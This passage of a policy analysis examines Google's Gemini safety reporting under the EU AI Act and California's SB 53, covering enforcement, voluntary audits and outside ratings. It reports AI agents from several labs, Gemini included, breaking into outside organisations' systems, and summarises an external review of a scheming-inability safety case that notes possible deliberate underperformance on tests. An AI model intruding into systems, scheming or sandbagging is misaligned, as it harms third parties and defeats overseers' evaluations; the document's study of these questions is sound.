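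SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The law does not specify whether each day of delay is a separate violation. If a court found that Google published Argon's transparency report 13 days late and treated the delay as one violation, Google would pay at most $1 million. For a company of Google's size, the publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

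The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler, companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission wanted to know how companies:

- prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models
- give outside evaluators access and respond to outside safety recommendations
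- monitor the use of models after release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It contacted those that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions. Companies must reply to formal requests. If a company ignores one, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering.

It is unclear whether Google received any of these requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients. She told Euractiv that the safety request had not gone to every company, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Google did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it.

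Google's flagship models almost certainly pose systemic risk under the Act, so the company is an obvious candidate for the safety questions, though it may have answered them informally. The Commission could also have asked about the 14 Google models for which the AI Accountability Lab found no training-data summary.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. These may have been the August requests, since Virkkunen described similar topics. The reports do not name Google as a recipient, although Gemini had also broken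 into other companies' systems.

That does not show that the AI Office ignored Google or was satisfied with its answers. Some actions would normally become public, but others could stay private for months.

| Possible action against Google | Would the public normally find out? | Known case about its safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| EU request for information | Not necessarily | None confirmed |
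| EU fine | Probably | None |
| Inquiry by California's attorney general | Not necessarily | None |
| Penalty under SB 53 | Yes, because it requires a lawsuit | None |

The lack of any known penalty is therefore good evidence that neither authority had penalised Google by early December 2026. That no inquiry is known is much weaker evidence that none took place, especially in the EU, where the AI Office does not publish a list of who receives its requests.

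SB 53 appears to remain in force, since in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen it. However, the law does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could weaken or end the Californian duties.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called requests for information a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act, according to Soares. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, said the AI Office had the legal powers but needed political backing, resources and technical expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab warned that a company can answer a complaint by saying it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. This is a particular problem with Google, which often replaces models within months.

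### Government review and outside auditors

Riley reported that in September Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release review of Argon. Officials could learn more from such a review than from a written report if it lets them test the model themselves. It is unclear what they tested, what they found or whether Google changed anything as a result. Because the review was voluntary, Google's participation does not mean that the government approved the release.

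Google also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, along with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported it on 30 September. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed.

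| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls on its models |
| January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Unexpected access of this kind is a fair description of what went wrong with Gemini in May.

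An auditor could see far more of Google's evidence than the public can. But the companies agreed no deadline for the audits, and none of the five commitments is to publish the findings. Google will also choose and pay its own auditor. Companies do the same with their financial auditors, but those auditors publish a signed opinion on whether the accounts are accurate. A safety auditor could likewise state publicly whether Google's model cards and safety reports match its internal results. That would make the public documents more credible without revealing any secrets.

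### The arguments for secrecy and for publication

There is a strong security argument for keeping some information confidential. A detailed account of how Argon completed an attack could help someone repeat it, and a list of the prompts that got past its safeguards would be even more useful to an attacker. Trade secrets also deserve some protection. If Google published a model's size and training methods, competitors could copy its work, including those that take less care over safety.

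Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. A company that has to publish every doubt about a model has a reason to write fewer of them down, so regulators might learn less from a public report than from a confidential one. But the AI Office can fine the companies that report to it, so they have reasons to be guarded even in private.

None of these arguments justifies withholding everything Google has left out of its public documents, such as how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues. Companies may also want to withhold a result because it is embarrassing, and outsiders usually can't tell whether this is the reason.

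Because of secrecy, regulators, hired testers and auditors may see evidence that is unavailable to the people a cyber attack would harm. Those people have to trust Google to supply the evidence and the regulator to read it carefully.

Outsiders can examine a company's safety claims more closely when it publishes more evidence, as Google DeepMind chose to do with one safety case. In 2025, the company's researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They also released the tests they had used. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of that argument by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months.

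Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human. It said tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have this combination.

The reviewers cited two accidents to challenge the first step. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither accident involved stealth, yet ordinary controls failed to stop the change that caused it. A model with access to important systems might therefore not need exceptional stealth to do great damage.

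They also found that the tests supported a narrower conclusion than Google DeepMind had drawn. The results were moderate evidence that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

Publication also let the reviewers see what the safety case left out. It did not define severe harm. It covered "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether Google had used the safety case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research.

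The AI Office could put such questions to Google in private, but a review this thorough takes a lot of work. Barrett and colleagues estimate that theirs took about four person-months. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn. If each had needed a similar review, the AI Office would have needed about ten people working full time on Google alone to keep up. Outside experts can do some of this work if they have the evidence.

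Reviews like this may not finish in time to affect a release. This one appeared more than a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro, when Google had already released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its criticisms were still useful because Google continues to test its models for stealth and situational awareness.

The safety case also weakens the argument that companies will be candid only in confidence, because Google DeepMind openly listed possible flaws in its own reasoning. It may have found this easier in a research paper than in a document that had to justify a launch. Barrett and colleagues recognised that public criticism could discourage companies from publishing safety cases. They described the gaps as typical of the field and praised Google DeepMind for making the review possible.

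They recommend some form of open review even when part of the evidence must stay secret. The developer should disclose that the secret evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted outside reviewers examine it. For its cyber tests, Google could publish the scores, withhold the attack scenarios and name an independent reviewer who has read the scenarios.

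## Whether the laws caused the change

Google published much fuller safety documents for Gemini 4 Argon than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published them sooner. EU law clearly caused one new document, the summary of training content. Public criticism and the models' growing abilities explain more of the changes in the documents about severe risks than the legal deadlines do, although EU rules probably influenced what Google wrote in them.

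### Outside ratings

Two outside ratings cover Google before the duties began, but only one also covers it afterwards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies' safety practices on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose.

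| Rating | Period covered | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2025 | Published 17 July 2025 | 1.76 (C-) | 2.10 (C) | 2.64 (C+) |
| Future of Life Institute, Winter 2025 | Published December 2025 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | Evidence up to 3 June 2026 | 2.01 (C) | 2.28 (C) | 2.66 (C+) |
| Stanford, 2024 | Published May 2024 | 47 | 49 | 51 |
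| Stanford, 2025 | Leading models as of May 2025 | 41 | 35 | 46 |

Google's score rose by a quarter of a point between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. OpenAI's rose by 0.18, and Anthropic's hardly changed. The scores are averages of grades from experts, who decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. For 2026, the institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The rise in Google's score is therefore weak evidence that the company improved.

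The institute also grades much more than documents. Google's best grade in 2026 was a B- for information sharing, but none of the ten indicators in that category measures whether a model card appeared on time. One indicator is whether a company has signed the EU Code of Practice, so signing could raise Google's grade even if it published nothing more.

Google received a C+ for risk assessment, which is closer to the subject of its safety reports. Reviewers found Google's model cards slightly less detailed than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. They also noted that Google had "no formal audit" and paid its outside testers. They criticised the company for abandoning earlier promises to pause development, and for not making clear who can stop a release over its executives' objections. The reviewers had not seen the Argon report, which Google published four months after the institute stopped collecting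 evidence.

Google's score on the Stanford index fell from 47 to 41, but this does not mean that Google disclosed less after the duties began. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored Gemini 2.5 mainly from a report that Google prepared before the EU duties applied. Most of the indicators had also changed, with 55 of the 100 new and only nine unchanged.

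The Stanford scores are more useful as a baseline. Google earned one of five points for disclosing risks and two of five for disclosing safeguards, while OpenAI and Anthropic each earned three for risks and four for safeguards. Only four of the 13 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, had tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Gemini 3 Pro's same-day documents would probably have earned Google the point for doing so.

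Companies that had signed the EU Code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that had not. Open companies may be more willing to sign, so this gap doesn't show that the Code made them more open. Wan and colleagues believed that the Code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, also helped write the Code and had no obvious reason to play down its influence.

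They did think the Code affected what Google wrote about. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code named it as a systemic risk. But OpenAI and Anthropic signed the same Code, and Zvi noted that other major developers did not treat manipulation as a top-level threat. The Code may have given Google a reason to add the risk, but it did not lead every signatory to do so.

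A different method can produce a very different ranking. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documentation for Gemini 3 and other models and placed xAI among the leading companies, at about 80%, whereas Stanford gave xAI 14 out of 100. The paper took its EU criteria from Annex IV of the AI Act, which concerns high-risk AI systems, so its scores do not show whether Google met its duties for general-purpose models.

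### Checks against SB 53

None of these ratings measures whether a company complied with the law. The Future of Life Institute gave its 2026 reviewers the relevant parts of SB 53 and the EU Code, but only as background.

The Midas Project, a non-profit, comes closer with Watchtower, a tracker that compares companies' conduct with their own safety policies. Departures from those policies can matter legally because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The project's complaint against Google concerns the Deep Think upgrade of February 2026, which ran on the new Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson first told the project that the upgrade ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further evaluations had confirmed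 the upgrade was safe to launch.

If SB 53 covered that model, failing to do an evaluation that the framework required could have broken the law. But Google said it had done extra tests, and outsiders cannot tell when it did them or whether they met the framework's standard.

That month, the project also accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cyber risk but did not appear to have added the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher objects that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

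The dispute shows how the law can discourage precise promises, because a company can defend itself more easily if its framework is vague. Google's promise to reassess models with "meaningful new capabilities" gives it wide discretion over which models to reassess.

Companies can also change the commitments in their frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define the term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, and it does not require a list of the changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of AI companies' frameworks. Under a strict standard, the companies' own accounts did not identify 64% of the material changes. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely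 to disclose these than changes that strengthened one.

These figures combine several companies, so they do not show how openly Google revised its own framework. An AI model also did the first round of coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. Google updated its post about the framework when it published version 3.1 in April 2026, as the new duty would lead one to expect, but it had written the original post for the September 2025 version, before that duty existed.

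### OpenAI and Anthropic under the same laws

OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing risk results at release in spring 2025, before either law applied. Google caught up with them in November, when it did the same for Gemini 3 Pro. If the laws had been the main cause of the change, all three companies should have changed their release documents at about the same time.

OpenAI continued this practice after SB 53 took effect, publishing a safety report with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The report describes the safety training specific to that model and builds on safeguards OpenAI had already introduced for its coding products. Google likewise relies on earlier documents to describe many of its safeguards.

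Anthropic published an assessment of Claude Mythos's hacking abilities in April 2026. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Anthropic waited until June to release a public version with safeguards. The model's abilities explain this caution better than any legal deadline.

SB 53 had a clearer effect on a different kind of document, the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published shortly before the law took effect to meet its requirements. Zhu found that the framework's promise to explain updates within 30 days follows the law's wording almost exactly. Gallagher considers the framework much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy because it defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. The law therefore did not necessarily strengthen Anthropic's commitments.

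Even a detailed report can mislead. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Google makes a similar judgement in the Argon report, finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Readers can't know whether Google's judgement is more reliable without an outside review that has access to internal evidence.

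### Documents that Google connects to a law

If Google said it wrote a document to comply with a law, that would be better evidence than a coincidence of dates. The summaries of training content are the clearest example. *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, describes two of them, for Gemini 3 and for Gemma 4, a family of downloadable models. Each is eight pages long and follows the EU AI Office's template. Google had not voluntarily published anything similar, so there is little doubt that the EU AI Act was the reason.

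Even here, Google seems to have responded more to the prospect of fines than to the duty itself, since it published the overdue Gemini 3 summary only a month before the Commission could impose them.

Google gives reasons other than the law for its risk documents, or gives none. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind says it added information to give developers "deeper insights" and help them build more responsible products. The EU duty to inform companies that build on a model has much the same purpose, so this explanation fits a legal motive but does not confirm one. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google attributes its approach to "the broader conversation on Frontier AI Safety and Security Frameworks". "Safety and Security Framework" is the EU Code's term, and Google later called its Argon document a "Safety & Security Report". The wording again suggests an EU influence, but Google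 does not say that the Code required it to publish the report.

Google's silence about California is weaker evidence than it may seem, because existing model cards can satisfy SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. Google might also avoid calling a card a legal disclosure because the label would invite people to check the card against the law's requirements.

### Four explanations

Three comparisons between major releases help to separate the possible causes.

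| Releases compared | What had changed | What happened to the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | Months of criticism; EU duties in force | Much fuller, and ready on the day of public release |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | SB 53 in force | Fewer scores, no new framework report at release, and a card a week after first outside access |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon | EU enforcement powers; a model that might have reached two CCLs | Much fuller, and ready for the public release but 13 days after first outside access |

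If the laws caused the change, the documents should have improved around August 2025 and January 2026, and perhaps again when EU enforcement began in August 2026. They should also contain what the laws require. The Gemini 3 Pro documents fit this pattern, but the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card does not. It came out seven weeks after California's SB 53 took effect and lacked four of the eleven items listed in the law. The law may not have covered that model, but then it would not explain the card's contents either.

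The timing in August 2026 fits a legal cause better. Google ran a full set of severe-risk tests on Gemini 3.7 Flash itself and published the model card 11 days after the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. But three weeks later, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google went back to relying on an earlier model's results.

The EU Code could also have an indirect effect, because once Google has written a Model Report for the AI Office, it can publish an edited version with little extra work. Google should then be able to publish a detailed report for every major model, but it released 3.1 Pro without one.

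Similarities between Google's documents and the legal requirements are also poor evidence that the laws caused the change, because the laws and company practices influenced each other. As Gallagher explains, lawmakers built SB 53 and the EU Code around safety frameworks that companies had already written, so some of Google's documents may match the requirements because the requirements followed existing practice.

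Google's documentation improved soon after critics complained in 2025, and on the points they raised, as we would expect if Google was responding to them. Google published severe-risk results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 28 April 2025, 12 days after the model's first card and more than three months before the EU duties began. It then published detailed results for Deep Think in August and had Gemini 3 Pro's documents ready on release day. The critics had also asked who the outside testers were, and Google named some of them in its launch post for Gemini 3 Pro.

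Outside ratings added to the pressure. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, announced the institute's July 2025 grades. The documents may later have become thinner partly because smaller models attract less attention and therefore less criticism. When people asked about the Deep Think upgrade in February 2026, Google said it had run extra safety tests.

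But Google knew in 2025 that the EU duties were coming, so some of what looks like a response to critics may have been preparation for the law. The dates alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

Competition could push Google to publish more safety documentation or less. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest AI companies want to avoid very low transparency rankings but gain little from being much more open than their rivals. On this view, Google would match its competitors' usual practice and cut back when it needed to release models quickly. Gemini 3 Pro and the later Flash models fit both parts of this prediction. So does Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu announced as Google's strongest model, without a technical report, only 15 days after Argon's public release.

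Competition can also influence the laws themselves. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might protect the company's lead by hindering its rivals. Competition is a less convincing explanation for the Argon report, which must have taken a lot of work at a time when Google was releasing a new model every few weeks.

The documents may have grown because the models became more dangerous. If so, their length and detail should depend on test results, not on legal dates. The Argon report fits this explanation best, because Google could not rule out that the model had reached two CCLs and so had to justify the release by showing that its safeguards worked. The Deep Think card and the new tests for Gemini 3.7 Flash also fit, since both models had crossed the CBRN alert threshold.

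This explanation does not account for the improvement in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both crossed the cyber alert threshold, and Google judged that neither had reached a CCL. Yet Google took 34 days to publish the severe-risk results for 2.5 Pro and released those for 3 Pro on the same day as the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the same threshold, but Google's account of it was much shorter. Criticism and preparation for the EU rules better explain the difference between 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro.

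Having a dangerous model also doesn't force a company to publish anything. Google's framework required it to justify the release of Deep Think internally, and Google kept that safety case private. But by October 2026, it had another reason to show its evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department had cited national security in June when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release. Google could expect the US government to look closely at Argon, regardless of what EU or Californian law required it to publish.

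Gemini 4 Carbon is a good test of these explanations because it is stronger than Argon and came out under the same laws. If danger or legal duty determines how much Google publishes, Carbon's report should be roughly as detailed as Argon's. A short card that relied on Argon's results would suggest that the pace of competition mattered more.
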